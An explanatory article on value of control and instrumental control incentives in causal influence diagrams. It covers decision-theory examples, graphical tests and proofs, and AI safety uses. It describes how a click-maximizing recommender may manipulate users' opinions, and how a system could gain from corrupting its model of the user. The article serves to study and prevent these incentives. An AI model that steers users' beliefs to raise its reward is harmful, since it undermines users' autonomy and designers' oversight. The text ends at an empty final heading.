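# Value of control in causal influence diagrams

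## Influence diagrams and the original idea of value of control

In decision theory, the value of control of a variable is the amount by which a decision-maker's best attainable expected utility would rise if it could also choose the rule that sets that variable. The variable is one the decision-maker does not already set, such as a price or the accuracy of a forecast. Decision analysts, who study choice under uncertainty, developed the idea between 1986 and 2010 to examine clients' models. AI safety researchers adopted it later because an artificial agent may try to control whatever it would gain from controlling. *Agent Incentives* (2021), by Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and three co-authors, provided a test for determining from a diagram alone whether a variable can have value of control.

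### Nodes, arrows and policies

*Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) dates the invention of the influence diagram to the mid-1970s, when it replaced unwieldy decision trees. An influence diagram consists of nodes and arrows, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. Each node is a decision, an uncertain variable or a utility, and the decision-maker wants the sum of the utilities to be large. An arrow into an uncertain variable or a utility means that its value depends on the node at the arrow's tail. An arrow into a decision is an information link, which means that the decision-maker observes the variable at the arrow's tail before deciding.

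Most of what follows uses an example from Shachter and Heckerman (2010), *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*. A firm must choose its inventory after seeing a forecast of demand but before knowing demand itself. Demand has arrows to the forecast and to profit, the inventory decision has an arrow to profit, and an information link runs from the forecast to the inventory decision. Shachter and Heckerman give no figures, so suppose that demand is equally likely to be high or low, that the forecast is right 70% of the time in either case, and that profit is 1 if the stock matches demand and 0 otherwise.

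A policy assigns a decision to each possible set of observations. The firm has four deterministic policies. Its expected profit is 0.7 if it stocks what the forecast indicates, 0.3 if it does the opposite, and 0.5 if it ignores the forecast and always stocks high or always stocks low. The first policy is optimal, so the value of the decision problem is 0.7.

In a causal influence diagram, every arrow between variables represents a direct causal effect. In the older literature, Shachter and Heckerman require arrows to be causal only downstream of a decision, so they have to add a decision node for each intervention they want to discuss. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, require causal arrows throughout the diagram, so they can consider an intervention on any variable without adding nodes.

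### Hard and soft interventions

Working out what an intervention changes requires knowing how each variable gets its value. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, uses models in which every variable except the decision is a fixed function of its causes and a noise term from outside the diagram. The noise terms are independent of one another and are the only source of randomness. In the inventory problem, the forecast could have a noise term that equals 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The forecast copies demand when the term is 0 and reverses it when the term is 1. The decision has no function until the agent picks a policy. After that, the values of the noise terms determine all the other variables.

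A hard intervention forces a variable to one value, regardless of its causes. Setting the forecast to "high" cuts the arrow from demand to the forecast and leaves the other variables' functions unchanged. A soft intervention replaces the variable's function with another function of the same inputs. For example, repairing the forecast so that it copies demand without error keeps the arrow from demand in place. The new function may also ignore its inputs and always return the same value, so a soft intervention can do anything a hard one can.

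### What control is worth

Carey's thesis gives a simple example in which a player earns 1 for correctly guessing which way up a fair coin has landed and 0 for guessing wrong. Without seeing the coin, the player expects to earn 0.5. If the player can set the coin to heads, it guesses heads and earns 1, so the value of control is 0.5. Value of information is the corresponding gain from observing a variable before deciding. It is also 0.5 here, because a player that has seen the coin always guesses right.

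The two measures agree in this game only because heads and tails are equally good for the player. They differ when one outcome is better than the other, as in a 1990 example by James Matheson that *Value of Evidence on Influence Diagrams* (Ezawa, 1994) reworks. A planner can send a landing craft to Mars or to Venus, and the mission succeeds with probability 0.6 in either case. Success on Mars is worth 50 and failure there 10; success on Venus is worth 100 and failure there −10. Venus is the better choice, with an expected value of 56 against 34. A planner who knew the outcome beforehand would choose Venus if the mission was going to succeed and Mars if it was going to fail. The expected value would then be 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64, so information is worth 64 − 56 = 8. A planner who could decide the outcome would rule out failure and choose Venus for a value of 100, so control is worth 100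 − 56 = 44.

*Agent Incentives* credits the definition of value of control to Ross Shachter (1986), Matheson (1990), and Shachter and Heckerman (2010). Shachter's 1986 paper, *Evaluating Influence Diagrams*, contained an algorithm that finds the optimal policy directly from the diagram, without a decision tree. An analyst could therefore alter the diagram, solve it again and compare the two results, and value of control is one such comparison.

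Early calculations used a shortcut. Ezawa computes how much the expected value changes when each outcome is learned (+44 for success, −46 for failure) and takes the largest increase as the value of control. This is correct for the space mission, because its outcome has no uncertain causes in the diagram. It can be wrong in other diagrams, because learning that an outcome has happened can change the expected value by a different amount than making it happen.

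### Do, control and revelation

Shachter and Heckerman describe value of control as the most that a decision-maker should pay a "hypothetical wizard" to control the distribution of an uncertain variable in the best possible way. This price equals the difference in value between the diagram with the wizard and the diagram without, because they assume that the decision-maker cares about total value or an increasing exponential function of it. With other attitudes to risk, the price and the difference in value could differ.

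Shachter and Heckerman then compare the value of control with two other measures. The value of do is the most one should pay to force the variable to its single best value rather than leave it alone. The value of revelation is how much better off one would be on observing, without intervening, that the variable had taken its best value. It is hard to think of this as a price, since one cannot buy a favorable observation. They credit Ronald Howard with suggesting the measure, and its name had already appeared in *Evidence propagation and value of evidence on influence diagrams* (1998). The value of control concerns the whole rule that leads from the variable's causes to the variable. The wizard chooses among all such rules, whose number grows exponentially with the number of situations the causes can produce.

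For the forecast there are only four rules without randomness. The firm knows which one is in force and adapts its stocking to it.

| Rule for the forecast | Best stocking policy | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| As it stands, right 70% of the time | Follow the forecast | 0.7 |
| Always "high" | Either level | 0.5 |
| Always "low" | Either level | 0.5 |
| Always right | Follow the forecast | 1 |
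| Always wrong | Do the opposite | 1 |

Forcing the forecast to "high" would cut expected profit from 0.7 to 0.5, because a forecast that never varies carries no information about demand. The firm would decline the offer, so the value of do is zero. A perfect forecast would raise expected profit to 1, so the value of control is 0.3. A forecast that is always wrong would work just as well, provided the firm knows it is always wrong. The firm would also pay up to 0.3 to observe demand directly. Shachter and Heckerman note that these two amounts are equal when the forecast has at least as many possible values as demand. If demand had three equally likely levels and the forecast could only read "high" or "low", even the best rule for setting the forecast would let the firm match demand only two times in three.

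The same effect appears in *The Value of Information and Control*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence. In its example, an agent decides whether to check for smoke and then whether to call for help, and the problem has a value of −22.6. If the agent controls whether there is smoke without knowing whether there is a fire, the best value it can attain is −23.2, because smoke is then no longer evidence of fire. If it sees whether there is a fire before it sets the smoke, and remembers this when it decides whether to call, the value rises to −2.0. That gain comes from seeing the fire, and Poole and Mackworth advise being explicit about what the controller can observe.

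In a 2002 paper, Lu and Druzdzel used the name "value of intervention" and claimed that it was more general than value of control. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, who interpret do as a hard intervention and control as a soft one, write that Lu and Druzdzel claimed this "seemingly incorrectly". On this reading, the value of do can never exceed the value of control.

Revelation is different again, as Shachter and Heckerman show with an example about income tax. Income affects tax, and both affect disposable income. With probability 0.9, a person earns 100 and pays 30 in tax; otherwise they lose their job, earn nothing and pay no tax. Expected disposable income is 63. Setting the tax to zero would raise this to 90, so the value of do is 27. Learning that the tax is zero, however, would mean that the job is gone and disposable income is zero. The best news about tax is that the bill will be 30,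 which raises expected disposable income to 70, so the value of revelation is 7. Control, here the choice of a tax for each level of income, is also worth 27, because no tax is best at either level. It would be worth more than do only if the best tax differed between the two levels.

Shachter and Heckerman prove conditions under which such differences vanish. By their Theorem 10, the do and revelation measures are equal if, given the variable's value, it makes no difference to the objective whether someone forced that value or it came about by itself. Tax fails this condition, since a forced tax of zero is no sign of a lost job. If the variable has no causes apart from the intervention, choosing a rule just means choosing a single value, and all three measures are equal. This is the case for the outcome of the space mission and for the coin.

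Theorem 12 covers variables that have causes. Do and control are equal if the variable separates its causes from the objective, so that someone who knows the variable's value learns nothing more about the objective from its causes. (The condition on the arrows that guarantees this is called d-separation.) The objective then depends only on the value that the wizard's rule produces, so the value that is best in one situation is best in all of them, and a rule that always returns it is the same as forcing it. The value of revelation also equals the other two in this case. In Shachter and Heckerman's example, exposure to a disease affects infection, and infection affects health. If exposure has no other route to health, then forcing infection to be absent, choosing how infection depends on exposure, and learning that there is no infection are all worth the same. The forecast does not meet the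 condition, because demand also affects profit directly.

### Side effects

All of these calculations assume that the intervention acts on the chosen variable and affects everything else only through it. Shachter and Heckerman illustrate the danger of this assumption with W. W. Jacobs's 1902 story, in which a man wishes on a monkey's paw for wealth and receives it through the death of his son. In the man's diagram, the wish acts only on wealth, which adds to happiness. In the true diagram, the wish also has an arrow to his family's safety. The value of control for wealth is correct for the first diagram but is no guide to what he should pay for the wish. A software upgrade that fixes old bugs and introduces new ones has the same structure.

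Matheson and Matheson (2005), in *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations*, call an intervention "pure" if it has no side effects, and say that this idea lets them correct the earlier calculation of value of control. They also define an intervention's quality, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well it works. Perfect control of a variable can be worth a great deal even when slightly imperfect control is worth little, so an analyst who computes only the value of perfect control may recommend a bad purchase.

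Calculating any of these values requires the probabilities and the utilities. Far less was known about what could be determined from the arrows alone. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet established a graphical criterion for value of control, but *Agent Incentives* later acknowledged an incomplete one in Shachter's 1986 work. As Carey states it, a variable has zero value of control if no directed path leads from it to a utility. The criterion is sound, but it does not identify every variable with zero value of control. Suppose the firm receives a photocopy of the forecast along with the original. The criterion does not exclude the photocopy, because a path leads from it through the inventory decision to profit. Yet changing how the photocopy is made could not give the firm any information that the original does not.

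## The formal definition and the test on the diagram

To exclude the photocopied forecast, we need a rule that accounts for which observations are worth having, as well as which arrows lead to a utility. *Agent Incentives* gives such a rule for diagrams with a single decision, based on an exact definition of positive value of control.

### The definition

By Definition 15 of *Agent Incentives*, a variable X other than the decision has positive value of control if

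max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U under g]

Here U is the sum of all the utilities, π is a policy, and E is the expected value over the noise terms. The left side is the value of the problem as it stands (0.7 for the firm with its forecast), where the agent chooses only its policy. On the right side, the agent chooses π together with g, a new function for X, so the policy can adapt to that function. The right side is never smaller than the left, because the agent can choose X's existing function as g. Value of control is therefore never negative.

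As in any soft intervention, g may use only X's existing inputs and return only values in X's existing range. An agent that controls X can therefore change how X responds to its causes but cannot give X new causes.

So far, this concerns a single model, with its functions and probabilities filled in, but many models can share the same diagram. A diagram admits positive value of control for X if X has positive value of control in at least one of those models. This weaker property is the one that a test on the arrows can determine.

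### The test

Theorem 16 of *Agent Incentives* amounts to a short procedure:

1. For each observation, check whether the decision and the other observations d-separate it from every utility downstream of the decision. If they do, the observation is nonrequisite.
2. Delete the information links from all nonrequisite observations. The result is the minimal reduction.
3. Look in the minimal reduction for a directed path from X to a utility, that is, a route that follows the arrows forward. The diagram admits positive value of control for X if and only if there is one. (A utility counts as having a path to itself.)

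The first step uses d-separation, which determines from the arrows whether one variable can carry information about another for someone who already knows a set of variables Z. It considers every path between the two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Z blocks a path if a member of Z is the middle of a chain (A → B → C) or a common cause (A ← B → C) on that path, because someone who knows B learns nothing more about C from A along it.

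A collider, where two arrows meet (A → B ← C), instead blocks a path unless Z contains the collider or something downstream of it. For example, rain and a sprinkler may be independent, but for someone who knows the lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely. If Z blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given Z in every model with that diagram.

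Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, apply the test to a Mr Jones, who decides each morning whether to water his lawn. He sees the weather forecast, and he sees whether the newspaper has arrived. The weather affects both the forecast and the grass, the sprinkler affects the grass, and the greenness of the grass is his utility. The diagram has five arrows:

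- weather → forecast
- weather → grass
- forecast → sprinkler
- newspaper → sprinkler
- sprinkler → grass

The newspaper has two paths to the grass. The first is newspaper → sprinkler → grass, which the sprinkler decision blocks because it is the middle of a chain. The second is newspaper → sprinkler ← forecast ← weather → grass. The sprinkler is a collider on this path and does not block it, because the sprinkler decision is known, but the forecast does. The newspaper is therefore nonrequisite. The forecast is requisite because neither the sprinkler nor the newspaper blocks the path forecast ← weather → grass. The minimal reduction is the original diagram without the arrow from the newspaper to the sprinkler.

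| Variable | Directed path in the full diagram | Directed path in the minimal reduction | Admits positive value of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | weather → grass | weather → grass | Yes |
| Forecast | forecast → sprinkler → grass | forecast → sprinkler → grass | Yes |
| Newspaper | newspaper → sprinkler → grass | None | No |
| Grass | The utility itself | The utility itself | Yes |

Shachter's 1986 rule uses only the second column and excludes nothing here, because even the newspaper has a path to the grass through Mr Jones's decision. The new test also requires any observation on the path to be requisite, which excludes the newspaper. It excludes the photocopied forecast for the same reason, since the original forecast blocks every path by which the copy could inform the firm about demand.

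The two kinds of path in the procedure correspond to information and influence. Information can travel along an arrow in either direction, since wet ground is evidence of rain and rain is evidence of wet ground, but influence travels only forward. As Everitt and colleagues point out, this makes value of control easier to read from a diagram than value of information. The procedure needs to search paths regardless of arrow direction only to find out which observations the agent can ignore.

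The result for the newspaper depends on the restriction on g. Suppose Mr Jones could arrange for the paper to arrive only on days when it was going to rain. He would gain from this because the paper's arrival would forecast rain. Definition 15 does not count this as control of the newspaper, because the diagram has no arrow from the weather to the newspaper. An analyst who thinks an agent could create such a dependence has to draw the arrow before applying the test.

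### Soundness: without a path, control is worthless

A test is sound if, whenever it excludes value of control, value of control is zero in every model with that diagram. The soundness proof in *Agent Incentives* starts from the lemma that every model with one decision has an optimal policy that uses only the requisite observations.

To see why, we can start with any optimal policy for Mr Jones, which may treat days with and without a newspaper differently, and build a second policy that acts every day as the first one acts when the newspaper has come. Once Mr Jones knows the forecast and his own decision, the newspaper carries no further information about the grass. So whatever is best on a day with a newspaper is equally good on a day without one that has the same forecast, and the second policy does as well as the first. Any utilities not downstream of the decision would make no difference,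 because no policy affects them.

It may be unsafe to discard two observations together even if either could be discarded alone. Suppose the firm's photocopy is always exact. The original and the copy each add nothing once the other is known, so an analyst who relied on the probabilities of this one model might discard both, leaving the firm knowing nothing about demand. The d-separation test avoids this mistake because the arrows do not guarantee an exact copy, so the original stays requisite. More generally, *Agent Incentives* proves that if the arrows separate each of two groups of observations from the utilities given the other group, they separate both groups together from the utilities. It is therefore safe to delete all the nonrequisite links at once.

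Now suppose that X has no directed path to a utility node in the minimal reduction, and let the agent replace X's function with any function g.

1. The diagram stays the same, because g uses only inputs that X already had. By the lemma, the altered model has an optimal policy that ignores the nonrequisite observations.
2. Under this policy the links from those observations have no effect, so deleting them leaves expected utility unchanged.
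3. In what remains, X has no route to any utility. Expected utility under this policy is therefore the same whether X follows g or its original function.
4. The agent could have followed the same policy in the original model. The best it can attain there is at least as good as the best it can attain with g.

Controlling X therefore adds no value, whatever the probabilities and utilities are. Whatever rule governs the newspaper's arrival, Mr Jones can do just as well with a policy that ignores the newspaper.

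The same argument applies to controlling several variables at once. A diagram admits positive value of control for a set of variables if and only if at least one of them has a directed path to a utility in the minimal reduction. So if the test excludes each variable individually, controlling them together cannot have positive value either.

### Completeness: with a path, some model gives control a value

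A test is complete if, whenever it does not exclude value of control for a diagram, at least one model with that diagram has value of control. *Agent Incentives* proves that the test is complete by building such a model for every diagram that contains the required path. How the model is built depends on whether the path passes through the decision.

If the path avoids the decision, as weather → grass does, suppose every variable can be 0 or 1. X is set to 0, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything else is set to 0. Total utility is then 0 under every policy. If the agent could set X to 1, every later variable on the path would also be 1, including the utility. Total utility would then be 1, so the value of control is 1.

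If the path passes through the decision, control has to work by improving what the agent knows, but a requisite observation W may be correlated with utility without being useful. For example, if U = W + D, W affects utility, but the best decision D is the same for every W. According to *Agent Incentives*, Nielsen and Jensen's attempted 1999 proof of the related criterion for value of information showed that utility depends on the observation, but not that observing it changes what the agent can attain.

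In the model that closes the gap, the agent's best decision depends on the information it observes. In the simplest form of the model, a hidden variable S is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent observes W = X·S, chooses D from −1, 0 and 1, and receives U = S·D. Its utility is highest when D matches S, and W is its only information about S.

- With X = 0, W is 0 whatever S is. The decision cannot depend on S, and because S averages 0, so does utility. The best expected utility is 0.
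- With X = 1, W equals S. The policy D = W gives U = S·S = 1 every time.

If X starts at 0, controlling it therefore raises the best expected utility from 0 to 1. X determines whether the agent receives information from its source, and has no direct effect on the utility.

The proof needs a small adjustment when X is itself the observation and S is among its causes, as with Mr Jones's forecast and the weather. *Agent Incentives* still has the agent set X to the constant 1 in this case, but a forecast fixed at 1 is as uninformative as one fixed at 0. The proof works if the agent instead makes X copy S, which Definition 15 allows.

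The construction must also cover observations that are useful only in combination. Suppose there are two independent hidden variables, S₀ and S₁, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent sees W = X·S₀ and O = S₀·S₁, and its utility is S₁·D. With X = 1, neither observation alone reveals anything about S₁, but their product is S₁, so the agent can attain a utility of 1. With X = 0, W is always 0 and O alone reveals nothing about S₁, so the best expected utility is 0. In the diagram, O is a collider between S₀ and S₁, and observing it opens the path from W to the utility. For longer chains of colliders, the agent likewise multiplies all its observations together.

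Because the test is sound and complete, no test that uses only the arrows can improve on it. Any rule that excluded a further variable would be wrong for one of the constructed models.

A variable that passes the test has positive value of control in at least one model with that diagram, but not necessarily in the model at hand. The lawn diagram admits positive value of control for the forecast, but Mr Jones gains nothing by controlling the forecast if it is already perfect. He gains a little if the forecast is right 99% of the time, and he may gain a lot if it is no better than a coin toss. The diagram is the same in all three cases. A negative result is much stronger because it holds for every model with the diagram. The test therefore suits a designer who wants to show that an agent has no reason to want control of something, but it is of little help in ranking the variables that pass.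 *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that its results cannot compare the strength of different incentives.

### Why every arrow must be causal

A diagram can give the right probabilities under every policy and still give the wrong answer about control. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* shows this with a decision D that is 0 or 1 and a variable X that copies it. Utility is U = X + D, so the true diagram has arrows to U from both D and X. But X always equals D, so someone could leave out the arrow from X and write U = 2D. The two models produce the same values of D, X and U under every policy.

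The test gives opposite results for them. The true diagram has the path X → U and admits positive value of control for X, while the other diagram has no path from X to U. To put numbers on the difference, suppose that X could also take the value 2, although it never does while it copies D. An agent that controls X can then raise its best utility from 2 to 3 in the true model. In the other model the best utility stays at 2. (If X could only be 0 or 1, control would add nothing in either model, because choosing D = 1 already puts X at its maximum.)

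Reversing an arrow makes the diagram misleading in the same way. In the appendix's other example, Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, X copies Y, and U = X + D. The best expected utility is 1.5, and setting Y to 1 raises it to 2. If X is the random variable and Y copies X, the probabilities are the same, but setting Y has no effect on utility. Both of the misleading diagrams satisfy Shachter and Heckerman's weaker condition, which requires causal arrows only downstream of a decision. A test that covers every variable at once requires all the arrows in the diagram to be causal.

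Therefore, no amount of data on how the variables behave under different policies can show which diagram is right, but an experiment that forces X or Y to a new value could. *Agent Incentives* argues that the problem is less severe for artificial agents than for causal models in general, because many of the arrows follow from the designers' choices of what the agent observes and what its objective is. This is plausible for the arrows around the agent, but less so for arrows in the outside world, such as the effect of a post on a reader's opinions.

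A missing arrow can make the test exclude a variable wrongly. If the newspaper carrier rides across Mr Jones's lawn, the diagram lacks an arrow from the newspaper to the grass, and the test wrongly excludes the newspaper. A superfluous arrow between two variables is less serious. The diagram still fits the true model, in which that input has no effect, so the test may fail to exclude a variable but will not exclude one wrongly. An analyst in doubt about such an arrow should therefore draw it. This does not apply to information links, because an extra observation can make another one look nonrequisite.

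A fixed diagram also poorly describes a world whose causal relations change. If the newspaper started printing a weather report halfway through the summer, no single set of arrows would describe both halves well. *Agent Incentives* lists this among the limits of causal diagrams.

### The test in software

*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) presents a Python library that runs the test on diagrams with one decision. The user enters the arrows and marks the decision and the utilities, and a single command lists every variable for which the diagram admits positive value of control. The command needs no probabilities, but calculating the value of control requires both probabilities and utility values. The release notes on Safety CLI's *Pycid* page list a separate function for that calculation.

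Fox and colleagues run PyCID on the example of a system that chooses posts to show a user and aims to maximize clicks. The system does not know the user's original opinions and relies on an approximate model of them. The posts and the original opinions influence the user's later opinions, and the posts and later opinions determine the clicks. The model of the user is a requisite observation, so the minimal reduction is the same as the full diagram. PyCID lists all four variables other than the decision as ones that can have value of control: the original opinions, the model of them, the later opinions and the clicks. The system's choice of posts can affect the later opinions and the clicks, but no arrow leads from that choice to the original opinions or the model.

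## From wanting control to using it: instrumental control incentives

The recommender's posts cannot change two of the four variables on PyCID's list, the user's original opinions and the model of them. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues called positive value of control an "intervention incentive". By that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no way to do so. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) regard such results as a shortcoming and conclude that the definition overstates the incentives that shape an agent's policy.

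The objection is sound if the aim is to predict the program's next move, but value of control shows what an agent would like to influence if it could, as Everitt, Fox and colleagues put it. A chess program that can only move pieces cannot talk its opponent into resigning, but it might if it could also send messages. A designer deciding whether to let it send messages should therefore look at value of control. To predict what the program will do with the moves it already has, the designer needs a narrower concept. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* introduced this concept as the "control incentive", and *Agent Incentives* renamed it the instrumental control incentive.

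### Influence through a single variable

The narrower concept isolates the part of a decision's effect that runs through one variable. In an example from Carey and colleagues, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, and both affect the students' test results, which are the lecturer's utility. To add some figures, suppose the average mark is 70 if the lecture stays offline. Putting it online adds 5 marks because students can replay it, but subtracts 6 because fewer attend. The average would then be 69, so the lecturer keeps the lecture offline.

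Now consider a mixed case in which the lecture is offline but attendance is as low as it would have been online. The students lose the 6 marks without gaining the 5, and the average is 64. This quantity is a nested counterfactual, written U_{X_d}, where X is attendance and d is the decision to go online. We can calculate it in three steps:

1. Fix the noise terms and let the agent follow its policy.
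2. With the same noise terms, work out the value X_d that X would have had if the decision had been d.
3. Go back to the agent's own decision, force X to the value X_d and work out the utility.

By Definition 17 of *Agent Incentives*, an agent that has made observations o has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy,

E[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[U | o]

The 2020 version makes explicit that d is some alternative decision, so a single decision that produces a difference is enough. The lecturer has an instrumental control incentive on attendance because 64 differs from 70. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the definition by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. The incentive is present if the copy that acts through X affects utility.

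The definition requires only that the two sides differ, so it also covers influence that the agent would rather not have. Suppose that replaying the lecture is worth 8 marks instead of 5. The lecturer now goes online, which gives an average of 72. If attendance had stayed at its offline level, the average would be 78, so there is still an instrumental control incentive on attendance, even though the drop in attendance lowers the average. The definition guarantees only that the decision's effect on X matters to the agent, not that the agent uses X as a tool, as the word "instrumental" suggests.

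### The test on the diagram

Theorem 18 of *Agent Incentives* gives the corresponding criterion. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility, which may be X itself. In the lecturer's case, attendance and test results meet this criterion. Student illness also affects attendance but doesn't meet the criterion, because the lecturer's decision has no effect on illness.

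The soundness proof has two cases. If there is no such path, either the decision has no directed path to X or X has no directed path to a utility. In the first case, X_d equals X for all values of the noise terms, so forcing X to X_d changes nothing. In the second, forcing X to any value does not change utility. In both cases, U_{X_d} equals U under every policy.

The completeness proof reuses the copying model from the proof for value of control, but starts the copying at the decision. Utility then equals the decision, which can be 0 or 1, so the only optimal choice is 1. If X took the value it would have had under a decision of 0, utility would be 0 instead of 1, so there is an instrumental control incentive on X.

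### How the two concepts compare

Any variable X that passes this test also passes the test for value of control. Because X is downstream of the decision and the diagram has no cycles, a path from X to a utility cannot pass through the decision. The path therefore contains no information links, so it remains in the minimal reduction.

*Agent Incentives* describes the instrumental control incentive as a refinement of value of control. This is right for diagrams, but a variable with an instrumental control incentive in a particular model need not have positive value of control in that model. This follows from the definitions even for the simplest diagram, D → X → U. Let D and X be 0 or 1, let U equal X, and let X match D with a fixed probability. D = 1 is then an optimal decision for the agent.

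| Probability that X matches D | Expected utility with D = 1 | The same, but with X as it would be under D = 0 | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Present |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Present |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Absent |

Value of control falls as the agent gains control over X, because it measures only what the agent would gain from more control. So an analyst who calculates a value of control of zero cannot conclude that the agent will leave X alone. Checking the diagram avoids this mistake, since the diagram admits value of control for X in all three rows.

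The bottom row also shows that a path does not guarantee an incentive, because the decision there changes X but not its probabilities. The coin game also has a value of control of 0.5, but it has no path because a guess does not affect the coin.

### Redesigning the content recommender

In the content recommender example, the user's original opinions and the model of them can have value of control but not an instrumental control incentive. The user's later opinions and the clicks can have both, because the posts affect the later opinions, which affect the clicks. *Agent Incentives* suggests that if an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict, the system may get more clicks by first showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

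Designers can keep the user's opinions from affecting the reward, even though they can hardly stop posts from affecting those opinions. *Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding the system for the number of clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. The user's later opinions then have no path to the utility, so they admit neither an instrumental control incentive nor value of control. The system still has an incentive to choose posts that suit the user, because they raise predicted clicks.

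The model of the user still admits value of control, because the system would gain from a model that predicted a click on everything. The system cannot act on this while its posts have no effect on the model, but retraining the model on the clicks its posts produce would give it a way to do so.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, illustrates the redesign with a user who sees up to five suggested posts in turn and leaves after declining one. The user clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5. The user clicks on a first panda post with probability only 0.4, but then develops a taste for pandas and clicks on all the later ones. Five panda posts therefore bring 5 × 0.4 = 2 clicks on average, while five cat posts bring about 0.97, so a system that maximizes real clicks shows pandas. The redesigned system ignores the change of taste, estimates only about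 0.66 clicks from the pandas and shows cats. Removing the incentive roughly halves the average number of clicks in this example.

The redesign works only if the predictions are about the user's original opinions. If the model were trained on people who had already seen several posts, its predictions would reflect the effect of those posts. Carey and colleagues suggest treating posts as independent of one another or training the model on data in which each user sees only one post. The commenter objects that posts are not independent in practice and that using one post per user leaves much less training data.

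Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, raise a deeper problem. In their example, a mobile game chooses a new player's opponent in order to sell equipment. A player who loses to someone with a flashy, expensive sword may overrate it and buy it, although a plain longsword is just as good. Designers could instead reward the system for the purchases predicted from the player's original ranking of the items. But the player also learns about the game from the match, and this knowledge still affects the predicted purchases. If the knowledge and the ranking tend to change together, a system that chooses opponents for their effect on knowledge may shift the ranking just as if that were its goal.

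Carey and colleagues had similarly warned that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy. In a reply to Armstrong and Gorman, the framework's developers agreed that an agent may influence a variable as a side effect. They added "instrumental" to the name to distinguish the incentive from such side effects.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn the redesign into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Examples are political beliefs, which it may be unethical to rank at all, and the market price of an asset, which it may be illegal to influence deliberately.

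The designer chooses a default action, such as showing an inert post that changes nobody's opinions. The training process scores any other action by calculating its utility with the delicate variables held at the values they would have had under the default. By Proposition 1 of the paper, this score equals the effect of the action along the paths that avoid the delicate variables, plus a constant. In the diagram that describes this objective, no path leads from the action to a delicate variable, so an agent trained on this objective has no instrumental control incentive on any of them.

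The agent can still change the delicate variables by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require stability, which means that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut even when used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense, but regard proving stability as an open challenge.

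The objective is also hard to calculate. Without further assumptions, experiments can determine it only for effects within a single time step, because the same user cannot both see a post and keep the opinions that an inert post would have left. Carey points to Carroll and colleagues (2022), who infer a user's opinions from gradual shifts in behavior over long sequences of posts.

### Side effects and intent

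Carey defines an impact incentive to describe influence that serves no purpose for the agent. It is present if every optimal policy moves a variable more than a set distance from where a baseline policy would have left it. A diagram admits an impact incentive on a variable if and only if that variable and at least one utility are both downstream of the decision, though not necessarily on the same path. The user's later opinions meet this condition even in the redesigned recommender, because the posts affect both opinions and predicted clicks. The video that the user would prefer given their original opinions may also change those opinions.

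Designers can limit such effects with an impact measure, a penalty that grows as the variable moves away from its baseline. The penalty makes utility depend on the variable, which creates an instrumental control incentive for the agent to hold opinions in place. Carey considers this appropriate when designers know what state they want to preserve, for example if they want a recommender to counteract creators who push users toward extremism. A path-specific objective is better when users should be free to change their minds as long as the system does not steer them.

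Intent is closer to the instrumental control incentive. Following Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) and Ward and colleagues (2024), Carey asks whether a worse policy would have done at least as well as the chosen one if it had been guaranteed the same effect on a variable. If so, and no smaller set of variables would suffice, the agent intended to influence that variable.

The lecturer has an instrumental control incentive on attendance in both versions of the example, but intends to influence it only when the lecture stays offline. When replaying is worth 5 marks, the lecturer stays offline for an average of 70. Going online would have given 75 if attendance had stayed full, so the lecturer stays offline in order to keep attendance up. When replaying is worth 8 marks, the lecturer goes online for an average of 72. Staying offline would have given only 64 if attendance had been low, so the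 lecturer does not go online in order to lower attendance.

The diagram is the same for both lecturers, so no test on the arrows could distinguish them. Ward and colleagues proved that the test for intent is the same as the one in Theorem 18. Carey extends this result to a second version of intent, in which the chosen policy loses its effect on the variable. Intent also differs from an incentive in that it depends on the model the agent believes rather than the true model.

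### One system, two diagrams

Carey, who credits the example to Paul Christiano, shows that an incentive can disappear when an analyst draws the same system differently. A Q-learner learns to estimate the reward each action will bring in each situation, then takes the action with the highest estimate. If the analyst treats the whole Q-learner as the agent and the reward as its utility, the diagram has a path from the action through the next state of the world to the reward, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on the next state.

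The analyst could instead treat only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, with the estimate as its utility. The estimate depends on the current state and the action, so the next state has no path to the utility, and both tests now exclude it. But the program behaves exactly as before. Its influence on the next state may still be finely tuned to increase reward, because it learned its estimates from rewards that depended on such states.

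The redesigned recommender's reward also comes from a prediction. If the predictor is trained on data from users whose opinions earlier posts have changed, the system may again favor posts that manipulate opinions, even though the diagram of its objective shows no incentive to do so. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a related case, the actor-critic system, in which one component chooses actions that another predicts will bring high reward. Together, the two behave as if they were trying to control the world.

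### Several decisions

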